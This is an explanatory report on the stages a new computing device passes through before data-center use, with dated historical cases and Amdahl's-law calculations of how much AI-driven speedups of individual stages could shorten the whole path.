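# How much AI can shorten the path from a new computing device to data-center use

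## The seven stages from device idea to data center

Data-center chips contain billions of devices, the physical elements that compute, store or carry a signal, such as transistors and memory cells. A new kind of device goes through seven stages before data-center use: discovery, device design, process integration, circuit design, validation, manufacturing ramp and software adoption. AI has begun to shorten some of these stages a great deal. If AI designs a chip in weeks, how much sooner does a new kind of transistor reach a data center?

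AI can already complete small designs in hours or days rather than weeks. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described an AI agent that turned a 219-word list of requirements into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that a newer version had designed a circuit block that speeds up language models in 80 hours. Krishna, Krishna and Chin estimate that a full chip usually takes 18 to 36 months, more than $400 million and hundreds of people. Both of the agent's designs are far smaller than a data-center chip. More importantly, the agent worked with transistors it was given, so neither time includes developing a new one.

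Forecasts of AI computing power depend on how much AI can shorten this path. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the delay before AI benefits from its own improvements is about three months for software, many months for chip technology and years for new factories. An error in the chip estimate would therefore distort forecasts of how fast the whole process can run. Rules that identify advanced hardware by the features of today's chips also become less effective once a different kind of hardware does the same work.

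### A transistor with a new channel

A transistor is a switch. Current flows between two contacts through a strip of semiconductor called the channel, and a voltage on a third electrode, the gate, turns the current on or off. Chip makers have long improved silicon transistors by shrinking them, but a shorter channel must also be thinner, or current leaks through it when the transistor is off. Very thin silicon conducts poorly, according to *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* from imec, a Belgian research center. Certain other crystals come in layers about 0.7 nanometers thick and may still conduct well at that thickness.

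The table shows the route to the data center for a hypothetical transistor whose channel is a single layer of such a crystal. Laboratories have made closely related transistors from molybdenum disulfide (MoS2) and similar materials, and the obstacles described below come from those devices.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who does the work | What must be true before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
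| Discovery | A material or physical effect | A working laboratory device | University and institute researchers | Other groups can make the device and explain why it works |
| Device design | The laboratory device | A chosen shape, materials and performance targets | Device engineers at chip makers and institutes | Measurements and simulations show an advantage over silicon at useful sizes |
| Process integration | The device design | A repeatable manufacturing sequence and a rulebook for chip designers | Process engineers, with equipment makers | Designers can rely on the numbers in the rulebook |
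| Circuit design | The rulebook and a list of what the chip must do | A finished chip design | Chip designers | Checks turn up no remaining error that would stop the chip working |
| Validation | The first manufactured chips | A chip fit for production, or a list of faults | Test and reliability engineers | Chips run at full speed and should last for years |
| Manufacturing ramp | The approved chip | Chips in large numbers | Factory, packaging and test staff | Enough of the chips work, at an acceptable cost |
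| Software adoption | Chips mounted in servers | Ordinary data-center service | Software and data-center engineers | The chip handles routine work, which ends the path |

### From the laboratory to a factory process

In the discovery stage, a research group grows the crystal, puts metal contacts on a good piece of it and shows that the gate switches the current. One working transistor proves that the physics allows a switch, but not that the next one will behave the same way or that anyone could make a billion of them.

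Device design turns a laboratory specimen into something worth manufacturing. In *Process integration and future outlook of 2D transistors* (2023), O'Brien, Naylor and their Intel colleagues considered a stack of thin sheets, each serving as a channel with the gate wrapped around it. Six sheets fit into the height of four silicon ribbons, so each sheet needs to carry only two thirds of a ribbon's current for the stack to match silicon. Getting current into the sheets is harder. Most published work puts the metal contact on top of the sheet, but in the simplest way of building the stack, the metal touches only the edge. A good laboratory result for contacts therefore may not apply to the transistor a factory would want.

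The next stage is process integration, which means fitting the new device into a complete factory process that gives the same result every time. A factory process is the full sequence of manufacturing steps, with its materials, temperatures and machine settings. Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon or another material that each hold many chips. Machines add a layer of material, print a pattern on it, etch part of it away, and repeat these steps many times.

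Some manufacturing steps that work well for silicon do not work for the new channel. O'Brien and colleagues explain that the standard method of growing the insulator under the gate starts from unfinished chemical bonds on the surface, and a perfect sheet of the new crystal has none. Manufacturers traditionally tune how silicon conducts by firing impurity atoms into the crystal at high energy, but a sheet one layer thick cannot withstand this. Process engineers must replace each such step with one that does not harm anything already on the wafer.

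Work on the real materials has reached this stage. In June 2026 imec, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML presented a manufacturing route on 300-millimeter wafers, the size that leading factories use. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026) reports that 94% of the transistors worked. That is a strong research result but a long way from production. If failures were random, a circuit of just 120 transistors would work about once in 1,700 attempts.

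*Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of the field, describes a circuit of that size, a 120-transistor MoS2 microprocessor. Its makers went through about 130 batches, adjusting the crystal growth, layout and fabrication. The individual transistors were nearly 100% reliable, but yield, the share of manufactured chips or circuit blocks that work, was only 96.5% for the arithmetic units, 79.5% for the control units and 61.5% for the latches, which each store one bit.

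Process integration also produces the rulebook in the table, which engineers call a process design kit. It contains the factory's layout rules and mathematical models of its devices, which let designers simulate a circuit before it is built. In Intel's *Device Engineering*, Chung-Hsun Lin, who leads device engineering at Intel's foundry business, calls the kit an "implied contract" with customers. Customers want it long before the process is ready, so early versions contain projections, and engineers then work to make the silicon match them. Circuit design can therefore start before process integration is finished. This saves time, but designers may have to revise their work if the finished transistor misses its projected performance.

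### Checking the design, then the chip

Chip designers start with the process design kit and a specification. They describe the chip's behavior in a programming-like language, and software converts the description into logic gates, places them and routes the wires between them. Throughout this work, designers use simulation or mathematical proof to verify that the design meets the specification. They then hand the design over for manufacture, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, the stencils that print each layer. Krishna and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $30 million for one set of masks in TSMC's 2-nanometer generation. If the company finds a bug after tape-out, it has to pay for new masks to fix it.

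Validation starts when the first chips come back from the factory. *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (2017) follows the usual definitions, in which verification examines a design before fabrication and validation tests manufactured chips in real systems. Some authors, such as Wang in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), instead use verification to mean comparing a design with its stated requirements, and validation to mean checking whether those requirements suit the intended use. The first definitions are more useful for estimating time, because an error found after manufacture can require another manufacturing run.

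Such errors are common. *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of AI help with circuit faults, reports that a growing number of bugs go undetected until the chip is made, partly because companies cannot simulate a design indefinitely. Bugs are also harder to trace in a finished chip, because engineers can observe little of what happens inside it and cannot always reproduce a fault. If a corrected design must go back through manufacturing, the new version is called a respin.

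When a chip built with familiar transistors fails, engineers mainly suspect the design. With a new transistor, the cause may be the circuit, the factory process or the transistor itself, and a fault in the transistor sends the work back several stages. Lifetime is a particular worry, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that devices like the ones they demonstrated may fail reliability tests.

### From approved chip to working service

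During the manufacturing ramp, output rises from trial lots to full volume while engineers find the causes of bad chips. Testing now includes production screening, which checks each manufactured unit for defects. Wang distinguishes this from earlier testing of whether the design works across voltages, temperatures and workloads. For the new channel materials, *Post-Moore two-dimensional integrated electronics for angstrom-nodes* lists crystal defects, differences between wafers, yield and limits on processing temperature among the barriers to large-scale manufacture. The ramp may also require a new factory, which takes an average of 18 to 24 months to build, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2022).

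A chip in a server needs programs to be useful. The most specialized are kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. Jalapeño, the first chip that OpenAI designed for running its own models, illustrates the work that remains at this stage. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that samples were running AI workloads in the laboratory. Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) listed production qualification, software and preparation for large-scale operation as still under way, with first deployment planned by the end of the year. Each new family of models needed new kernels, but with AI's help the team brought three unplanned models to high performance within two months.

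Some of this work can begin before the chip exists. The agent in *Design Conductor 2.0* connected a simulation of its circuit to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A new transistor inside an otherwise familiar processor would need little new software, since existing programs would still run.

### Where the clock starts and stops

End-to-end time is the calendar time from the first working laboratory device to routine use in data centers. It starts partway through discovery, after the search for the first device but before the work of reproducing and understanding it. The search is excluded because searches rarely have a clear beginning. Routine use means that operators run ordinary workloads on the chip and treat it as standard equipment, so a demonstration rack does not count.

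By this measure, real transistors similar to the imagined one are developing slowly. A paper on single-layer MoS2 transistors dates to 2011, according to the reference list of *Wafer-Scale Films of Two-Dimensional Materials via Roll-to-Roll Mechanical Exfoliation* (2025). *Two-dimensional semiconductor transistors and integrated circuits for advanced technology nodes* reports that the industry's roadmap projects such materials will enter chips in 2034. If that projection holds, the step from that paper to chips will take 23 years, and data-center use will come later still.

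Other ways of counting give much shorter times. Intel counts almost seven years from concept to high-volume manufacturing for RibbonFET, its newest silicon transistor, but that count starts after the company had already decided to build the device. For the Jalapeño chip, OpenAI gives nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months to the same tape-out because they start with the hiring of the team in mid-2024. The time from that hiring to the planned first deployment is about two and a half years. None of the Jalapeño figures includes the invention of a transistor.

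How large a saving looks also depends on the period it is measured against. Saving 12 months would shorten a 16-month project by three quarters and a 23-year one by about 4%.

### Calendar time and hours of work

AI cuts the hours that people spend on a task, sometimes drastically, but this shortens the calendar time to a finished chip only if something was waiting for that work. Wang makes a similar point with three clocks that run at different rates: the time to produce a candidate design, the time to establish that it is acceptable, and the time to make or observe something physical.

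The time spent on physical work is harder to shorten. Wang cites industry figures from 2021 that put the average time for a wafer to get through the factory at about 12 weeks, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. An engineer who knew exactly what to build would still wait that long. Higher spending has not obviously shortened the wait either. SEMI, an association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, calculates that this time has grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, while spending on equipment per unit of wafer area rose by more than 150%. A stage's floor is the shortest time it can take, however much thinking is available.

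AI can still save calendar time by reducing the number of learning rounds needed to improve a process. In each round, engineers choose an experiment, make the devices, measure them and decide what to change. The MoS2 microprocessor took about 130 batches. Suppose each batch took a week and had to wait for the previous batch's results. The work would take two and a half years, and making the decisions between batches instantly would barely shorten it. Better decisions that reduced the number of batches to 40 would shorten it to about nine months. A laboratory with more equipment could also run ten batches at once, but it could not use the results of one to plan the other nine.

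## How long the stages have taken so far

To estimate how much time AI could save, we need to know how long each stage took without it. Chip makers rarely publish these durations, but they and the inventors do give dates for four milestones: the first working laboratory device, a version that looked manufacturable, the first product, and volume use. The gaps between these dates show roughly how long each stage took.

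A press release in May that schedules production for the end of the year is evidence of a plan, and only a later source can show that production happened.

### The fin-shaped transistor

In a traditional flat transistor, the gate controls the channel from above. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin silicon fin that stands up from the surface, and the gate also covers its sides. This gives the gate more control over the channel, so it can shut off the current in a much shorter one. *A fully depleted lean-channel transistor (DELTA)* (Hisamoto, Kaga and colleagues, 1990) described an early transistor of this kind. The paper appeared in a journal in January 1990, so the device existed by 1989.

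The version the industry adopted came from the University of California, Berkeley, a decade later. In 1996 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asked for switches smaller than 25 nanometers, when the industry was making 250-nanometer transistors. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), the Berkeley engineer Chenming Hu recalled that his team won the contract in 1997 and published a working device in 1999. Within months, Intel invited him to visit. In 2000 the team predicted that high-volume production was about 10 years away, according to Rhodes's *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (2011).

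Intel disclosed its own version, called Tri-Gate, in 2002. Its next public milestone came in September 2009, when it first demonstrated memory test chips, each with more than 2.9 billion of these transistors (Bohr and Mistry, 2011, *Intel's Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology*). In May 2011 the company showed processors running in a laptop, a desktop and a server, and the first FinFET chips came off its production lines that year. By 2015 all top servers used FinFET processors, according to *Chenming Hu*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

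The FinFET reached production 22 years after the 1989 device, 12 years after Berkeley's paper and nine years after Intel's disclosure. Routine data-center use followed within another four years.

### The high-k gate

A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. Chip makers had long used silicon dioxide and made it thinner with each generation, until current began to leak through it. *New Process Technologies* (Keast, Chen and colleagues, 2006) says this thinning ended in 2003, when the layer was about 1.2 nanometers thick. A "high-k" insulator gives the gate the same control with a thicker layer, but it needs a metal gate instead of the silicon one that chip makers then used.

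Few people expected hafnium-based transistors to work in a product. In Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors*, John Suehle of the US standards agency NIST explained that defects in the hafnium-based material trapped charge and made a transistor's behavior drift over time.

The dates of Intel's work are unusually well documented. In November 2003, Semiconductor Digest reported that a dedicated team had been working on the problem for five years, and Intel announced that it had identified both the insulator and the metals. According to an account by Intel engineers in IEEE Spectrum (2007), the team did not have convincing data for Intel's next manufacturing process until late 2004, when the company committed to the new transistor. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel unveils 45nm chip with high-k, metal gates* (2007) dates the first memory test chip to January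 2006 and reports working processors by early 2007. Production began later that year, and Semiconductor Digest soon described the analysis firm Chipworks' findings from taking apart one of the new server processors.

High-k therefore took about nine years to go from a dedicated team to a server chip. The step from memory test chip to production took just under two years for high-k and a little over two for Tri-Gate.

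### Gate-all-around transistors

The newest silicon transistors replace the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. Laboratories had made transistors with surrounding gates by about 1990, but not with the stacked sheets now in production.

Samsung was the first to manufacture gate-all-around (GAA) transistors. It presented its version in 2017, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *5/3nm Wars Begin*, and released a trial process design kit in May 2019. Samsung (2022) announced the start of initial production on June 30, 2022, but that date does not show when volume use began. TechInsights' *Samsung's Groundbreaking 3nm GAA Process* traced the first commercial use to a product from MicroBT, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* described the first process as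 low-volume and gave 2024 as the expected date for Samsung's high-volume version.

Intel counts almost seven years for RibbonFET, its gate-all-around transistor, starting in 2018, when Chung-Hsun Lin joined the company to lead the group that would work out its next transistor. By then researchers had known for decades that a surrounding gate works, and Samsung had already presented a version intended for manufacture. Intel's figure therefore leaves out discovery and covers only its own device design, process integration and later stages.

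That count also ends a little early. In the spring 2025 article that gives the figure, Intel also wrote that the process was only entering risk production, the early manufacturing that precedes full qualification. In October 2025 Intel still expected its Arizona factory to reach high volume later that year. The first server chip made with the process, Xeon 6+, launched in June 2026, according to its product director in *An Interview with Intel's Kira Boyko* (Cozma, 2026). RibbonFET took about eight years to go from the start of Lin's work to a server product.

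The stages overlapped in the same project. Intel released version 1.0 of the design kit in July 2024. By early August, a laptop chip and a server chip had come back from the factory and booted operating systems, less than two quarters after tape-out. Since wafers spend months in the factory, Intel's designers must have finished both chips using earlier versions of the kit. The server chip launched 22 months later.

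TSMC came last of the three. It began volume production of its first gate-all-around process in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025).

### A withdrawn memory and an unfinished transistor

Intel and Micron announced a new type of memory, 3D XPoint, in July 2015. They mentioned more than a decade of earlier research but, unlike Berkeley, gave no date for a first device. 3D XPoint kept data without power, like the flash memory in solid-state drives, but responded much faster. Intel sold the first products in 2017, under the name Optane, and later offered memory modules that fitted next to a server's ordinary memory. Programmers had to change their software to get the full benefit of these modules. The technology reached data centers but never sold well enough to survive. Micron left the business in 2021,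 and Intel announced in 2022 that it would wind down its own.

In 1998, researchers first demonstrated a carbon nanotube transistor, whose channel is a tiny tube of carbon atoms. After 28 years, these transistors are still not in volume production for logic chips. Keast and colleagues pointed to an experimental nanotube device with 10 times the performance of a silicon one of the same geometry, but they noted the difficulty of putting the tubes where a circuit needs them. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor* explains that manufacturers would still have to grow millions of densely packed tubes, all aligned the same way, and calls them notoriously hard to make after more than 30 years of research. That figure includes work on the material before the first transistor.

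### The cases by stage

In the table, "documented" means sources give dates for both ends of an interval. "Inferred" means at least one end is a judgment about when one stage ended and the next began.

| Stage | Fin-shaped transistor | High-k gate | Gate-all-around | 3D XPoint | Carbon nanotube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1989–1999, inferred | 1998–2003, inferred; includes the search for materials | About 1990–2018, inferred | Before 2015; start unknown | From 1998; end unclear |
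| Device design | 1999–2002, inferred | 2003–2004, documented | Intel: 2018–2024, documented; overlaps process integration | Before 2015; start unknown | From 1998; overlaps process integration |
| Process integration | 2002–2009, inferred; includes waiting | 2004–2007, documented; overlaps circuit design | Samsung: 2019–2021, inferred from its design kits | Until 2017, inferred | Unfinished |
| Circuit design | No dates; overlaps process integration | No dates; overlaps process integration | Intel: finished by mid-2024, inferred; overlaps process integration | No dates | Laboratory circuits only |
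| Validation | During 2011, inferred; overlaps ramp | During 2007, documented; overlaps ramp | Intel: 2024–2025, documented; overlaps ramp | No dates | Not reached |
| Manufacturing ramp | From 2011 | From 2007 | Samsung: 2022–2024, inferred from its plans | From 2017 | Not reached |
| Software adoption | 2011–2015, inferred; existing programs ran | Months, inferred; existing programs ran | Intel: first server chip in 2026; existing programs run | 2017–2022, then withdrawn | Not reached |

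Most of the documented intervals are in the later stages, because companies announce test chips, working processors and production. The move from a laboratory result to a serious candidate is not announced and often has no date. The baseline is therefore weakest for discovery and device design, even though they account for a large share of the total time.

### Failures, waiting and late roadmaps

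A list of past devices consists mostly of devices that succeeded. SemiAnalysis quotes Sri Samavedam, a senior vice president at imec, as saying that a concept usually takes about 20 years to get from demonstration to manufacturing. His estimate describes the concepts that reached manufacturing. Suppose ten devices start in the same year, three reach production after 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other seven never do. The successful devices took 15 years on average, but a device picked at random at the start had only a 30% chance of reaching production.

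A baseline drawn from today's processors would miss close alternatives to the designs they use. Hu's proposal to DARPA, for example, included both the FinFET and a flat transistor built in an extremely thin film of silicon on top of an insulator. Nobody could then supply wafers with a film that thin and uniform, and a supplier announced one only about a decade later. Real World Tech's *Intel's 22nm Tri-Gate Transistors* reports that Intel also considered the flat design but estimated that it would add 10% to the cost of a finished wafer, compared with 2–3% for Tri-Gate. The FinFET took over processors, while the flat design came to be used in optical and radio chips.

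Some of the time in the successful cases was also idle. Hu told IEEE (2020) that the FinFET took another decade after his team's results because the industry's way of shrinking transistors "was not broken yet". Intel had its own version, Tri-Gate, early enough for the *High-k Metal Gate Glossary* to list it as a candidate for the company's 2007 process. Intel used only the high-k gate in that generation and kept its transistors flat for four more years. Even in 2011 it had a flat transistor ready as a low-risk fallback.

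Dividing the FinFET's 22 years by an assumed AI speedup would credit AI with shortening years in which few people were trying to finish the device. High-k's nine years are close to a measure of continuous work, because leakage had already stopped the old insulator from getting thinner and Intel needed a replacement. Demand for a new device can also shorten the path, even if engineers work no faster.

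Company roadmaps, by contrast, make the stages look shorter than they are, because planned dates are often too early. In June 2020 Intel's chief technology officer, Mike Mayberry, predicted that gate-all-around transistors would be in high-volume production within five years. Cutress (2020), in *Intel to use Nanowire/Nanoribbon Transistors in Volume 'in Five Years'*, noted that Mayberry had not said whose transistors he meant, but took him to mean Intel's and expected them in 2023 or 2024. By June 2025, Samsung had been producing such chips for three years, while Intel and TSMC were still about half a year from volume production. Mayberry's forecast was therefore right for Samsung but slightly early for Intel and TSMC, and Cutress's was one to two years early.

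Samsung's own plan was less accurate. Cutress reports that when the trial design kit came out in May 2019, the company expected volume manufacturing in late 2021, two and a half years later. Initial production began just over three years after the kit's release, and high volume was later expected in 2024, about five years after it. Intel overran a 2011 roadmap by a similar proportion, even though the type of transistor did not change. Bohr and Mistry's presentation scheduled the company's 10-nanometer process for 2015, four years later, but Semiconductor Engineering reports that Intel shipped it in 2019 after several delays.

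Outsiders have predicted new devices both too early and too late. An analyst quoted by Semiconductor Engineering expected gate-all-around transistors from TSMC around 2022 or 2023, two to three years too early, although Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC met its own original schedule. Keast and colleagues suggested in September 2006 that high-k dielectrics might arrive "maybe in 10 years", but Intel had already committed to them, and chips using them were in production the next year.

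The timeline for the new channel materials described earlier is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Imec, ASML, and TSMC build complementary 2D material transistors at 50nm pitch* reports that imec expects them closer to 2041 than to the industry roadmap's date of 2034, which would lengthen the path to chips from 23 years to about 30.

### A working range for each stage

The ranges below are estimates of how long each stage takes for a device that eventually succeeds. The middle values exclude waiting time as far as the record allows. The high values include waiting time and delays caused by missing equipment or supplies.

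| Stage | Low (years) | Middle (years) | High (years) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 | 5 | 10 | Berkeley's funded work, 1997–1999; Intel's high-k team, 1998–2003; the FinFET's gap from 1989 to 1999 |
| Device design | 1 | 3 | 5 | High-k, 2003–2004; the FinFET, 1999–2002; the high value is a judgment |
| Process integration | 2 | 3 | 10 | High-k from commitment to working processors, then to production; the high value allows for a new kind of machine |
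| Circuit design | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Krishna and colleagues' estimate of 18 to 36 months for a full chip |
| Validation | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | High-k during 2007; Intel's gate-all-around chips; the high value allows for a respin |
| Manufacturing ramp | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Intel's gate-all-around server chip; Samsung, 2022–2024 |
| Software adoption | 0 | 1 | 4 | No new software for a familiar processor; the middle value is a judgment; the FinFET's spread through servers, 2011–2015 |

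The 10 years for process integration are based on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print finer patterns. imec reports that the industry took about 10 years to get from the first such machine to high-volume manufacturing. A device that works with existing equipment avoids this delay.

The evidence is weakest for software adoption. The FinFET took at most four years to spread through servers, and much of that time reflects rival manufacturers catching up rather than programmers adapting software. 3D XPoint did need new software, but it was withdrawn after five years on the market, so it does not show how long a successful adoption takes.

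The middle values can be checked against RibbonFET, which took between seven and eight years to get from device design to high volume. For the five stages from device design to manufacturing ramp, the middle values add up to 10 years. The total falls to eight if circuit design takes place entirely during process integration, as much of it did at Intel.

If the seven stages run one after another without overlap, the middle values add up to 16 years, the low values to seven and a half, and the high values to 36. The low total combines the shortest times from several devices, and none of the dated cases went from first laboratory device to data center that quickly. The high total is close to the time between the early gate-all-around transistors of about 1990 and Intel's server chip of 2026, though for much of that period the industry was still getting good results from simpler transistors.

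## Calculating the total speedup from the speedup of each stage

If the seven stages follow one another, the end-to-end time is the sum of their durations. Each stage's new duration is its old duration divided by its speedup. The end-to-end speedup is the old end-to-end time divided by the new one.

The same calculation works with shares instead of years. Let f be a stage's share of the old end-to-end time and s its speedup. After the speedup, the stage takes f/s of the old total. The end-to-end speedup S for seven stages is therefore:

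S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + f₇/s₇)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole program when only part of it runs faster. Amdahl (1967) doubted that computers with many processors would be much faster than a good single processor. About 40% of executed instructions managed data, and it seemed that these had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve this work but almost certainly couldn't cut it to a third, so adding processors could make the computer at most five to seven times faster.

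Amdahl's paper has no equations. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) gives the formula in its usual form. If a share f of a program must run in sequence and N processors divide the rest, the speedup is 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N). The speedup cannot exceed 1/f, however large N becomes, so a program that must run one tenth of its work in sequence can never run more than ten times as fast.

### An example with round numbers

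The table applies the formula to an 18-year path. The durations are round numbers for easy arithmetic and differ somewhat from the working ranges above. Suppose AI greatly speeds up device design, circuit design and software adoption but has no effect on the other four stages.

| Stage | Old time (years) | Share of old total | New time if three stages are 10 times faster | New time if three stages are instant |
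|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4 | 22% | 4 | 4 |
| Device design | 2 | 11% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Process integration | 5 | 28% | 5 | 5 |
| Circuit design | 2 | 11% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Validation | 1 | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| Manufacturing ramp | 2 | 11% | 2 | 2 |
| Software adoption | 2 | 11% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 100% | 12.6 | 12 |
| End-to-end speedup | | | 1.43 | 1.5 |

Even if those three stages took no time, the path would still take 12 years, and the end-to-end speedup would be 18/12, or 1.5. Making the stages ten times faster would give a speedup of 1.43. Making them instant would save only about seven more months.

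Averaging the stage speedups gives a badly wrong total. In the tenfold case, three stages have a speedup of 10 and four have a speedup of 1, so the average is almost 5, but the whole path is only 1.43 times faster.

The slow stages matter more as the others shrink. Process integration takes up 28% of the old path but 42% of the 12 years that remain once the other three stages take no time. Halving it would save two and a half years in either case, but it would raise the end-to-end speedup from 1 to 1.16 on the old path and from 1.5 to 1.89 on the shortened one. The AI developer Anthropic saw early signs of this effect in people's conversations with its model Claude. AI sped up some tasks far more than others, even within the same group of occupations, and Anthropic warned that the tasks it sped up less might become bottlenecks.

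The result depends heavily on the shares, which are often guesses. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applied Amdahl's law to commercial aviation, where companies have to build and test prototypes, convince regulators and replace expensive fleets. Duraisamy supposed that AI could address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck, which limits the speedup to about 1.4 times. If the figure were 60%, the limit would be 2.5 times.

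### Thinking and waiting within a stage

Each stage is itself a mixture of thinking and waiting. If thinking takes up a share c of the stage and AI makes it k times faster, the stage speedup is:

s = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

Suppose thinking takes up 40% of a five-year process integration stage, and AI makes it ten times faster. The two years of thinking shrink to about ten weeks, but the three years of waiting remain, so the stage speedup is 1.56. Even if thinking took no time, the speedup would be only 1.67.

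Only calendar time when the project is waiting for someone to think counts toward c. Analysis that engineers do while new wafers go through the factory does not count, so c is easy to overestimate.

It is also easy to overestimate k, because it has to cover all the thinking in the stage, including the parts where AI helps little. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work in which a person has to specify what people want in some of the decisions, because AI cannot predict it. In a simulation where 30% of decisions were of this kind, switching to a much more accurate AI that also corrected most of its own mistakes reduced human effort by a factor of only 2.3. This result follows from the model's assumptions, including that AI learns nothing during a task. The model also leaves out physical waiting, which would add more time.

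Research at AI companies shows that workers can speed up much more than their project does. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, noted that Anthropic put its overall research speedup "well short of" 2. METR considered this consistent with a speedup of more than 2 for the researchers themselves. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, one public forecasting model implies that labor would have to become about eight times faster to double overall progress. If Amdahl's law alone explained this relationship, labor would take up 57% of the project's time, and even instant labor would speed the project up by a factor of only 2.3.

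Some stages also have a floor, and their new duration is the longer of the calculated time and the floor. Suppose engineers spend 60% of a one-year validation stage analyzing faults, and do part of this work during a lifetime test that must run for six months. Making the analysis ten times faster gives a calculated time of five and a half months, but the stage still takes six because of the test. Similarly, if the floors of the seven stages added up to six years, no amount of thinking could make the 18-year path more than three times faster.

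### Stages that run side by side

The calculation so far applies when each stage starts only after the previous one finishes. In practice stages overlap, so the finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each must wait for the one before it. Shortening a task that is not on this chain does not bring the finishing date forward.

Suppose the manufacturing ramp and software adoption start together after validation and take two years each. The example path then takes 16 years instead of 18. If AI finished the software in a month, it would still take two years to make enough chips. Speeding up only the ramp would not help either, because software adoption would still take two years. If AI cut software adoption to six months and the ramp to 18 months, the path would be six months shorter.

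A large speedup can also move the critical path to another stage. A very unusual device might need three years of software work alongside a two-year ramp. Cutting the software work to one year would shorten the total by only one year, because the ramp would still take two.

Circuit design often overlaps with process integration, as it did for Intel's gate-all-around chips. If the two years of circuit design in the example also fit within the five years of process integration, the old path takes 14 years. Making device design, circuit design and software adoption instant still leaves 12 years. The end-to-end speedup is only 14/12, or 1.17, compared with 1.5 when all seven stages ran one after another. AI speeds up the same three stages in both cases, but with the overlap, two of them were not adding to the total time.

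Adding up overlapping stages as if they happened one after another overestimates both the original length of the path and the speedup. Faster circuit design may still be useful when the factory process determines the completion date, because designers could start later, with a more reliable process design kit, and have less to revise.

### Fewer rounds or faster thinking

Much of the work in the earlier stages consists of learning rounds, which combine thinking with waiting for machines. If each round has to wait for the results of the previous one, the total is:

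time = rounds × (thinking time per round + waiting time per round)

The table starts with ten rounds, each with one month of thinking and three months of waiting.

| Case | Rounds | Thinking per round (months) | Waiting per round (months) | Total (months) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Faster thinking | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Half as many rounds | 5 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
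| Both | 5 | 0.1 | 3 | 15.5 | 2.6 |

Making the thinking ten times faster saves nine months. Halving the number of rounds saves 20 months, even if the engineers think no faster, because each avoided round also removes three months of waiting. Even instant thinking would save only ten months, less than the 12 months saved by avoiding three rounds.

Choosing experiments well can reduce the number of rounds, because some experiments rule out more possibilities than others. If a fault has 16 possible causes, testing them one at a time could take 15 rounds, or five years at four months per round. If every experiment could rule out half of the remaining causes, the search would take four rounds, or 16 months. The possible causes of a real fault can rarely be split so evenly, and one process step can change the effect of another.

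Spending longer on analysis can even shorten the project. If engineers spent two months on analysis in each round instead of one, and this reduced the number of rounds from ten to seven, the project would take 35 months instead of 40. AI would increase the savings, since it can do two months' worth of analysis in much less than two months.

Thinking takes up a quarter of the original 40 months, so Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to 1.33. Yet the last row of the table reaches 2.6. There is no contradiction, because the law compares two ways of doing the same work, and here half of the work has disappeared. To include this in the stage formula, let r be the share of rounds that remain:

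s = 1 / (r × ((1 − c) + c/k))

In the example, r is 0.5, c is 0.25 and k is 10, which again gives 2.6. The most important number to estimate is usually r, and it is also the hardest. A speed test of an AI model measures something like k. To measure r, researchers would have to compare whole projects, or at least long series of experiments, with and without AI.

### The dispute over Amdahl's law in AI forecasts

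AI forecasters have argued about the same issue. The *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027, a widely discussed scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that AI research would go 25 times faster with an AI that could do the best human researcher's job, 250 times faster with a vastly better AI researcher, and 2,000 times faster with an AI far above humans at every mental task.

Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that such numbers require AI to speed up almost every detail of the research. The arithmetic supports this, since a speedup of 250 is possible only if the activities that AI does not speed up took at most 0.4% of the original time.

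The forecasters had anticipated the objection with an example. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, and AI doesn't speed it up. AI that was far better at choosing experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because fewer experiments would be wasted. This has the same effect as reducing the number of learning rounds. Newman replied that AI research consists of many different activities, and good choices in one cannot make up for slowness in all the others. Newman also expected that AI would learn to choose experiments well only late, after it had learned to carry them out.

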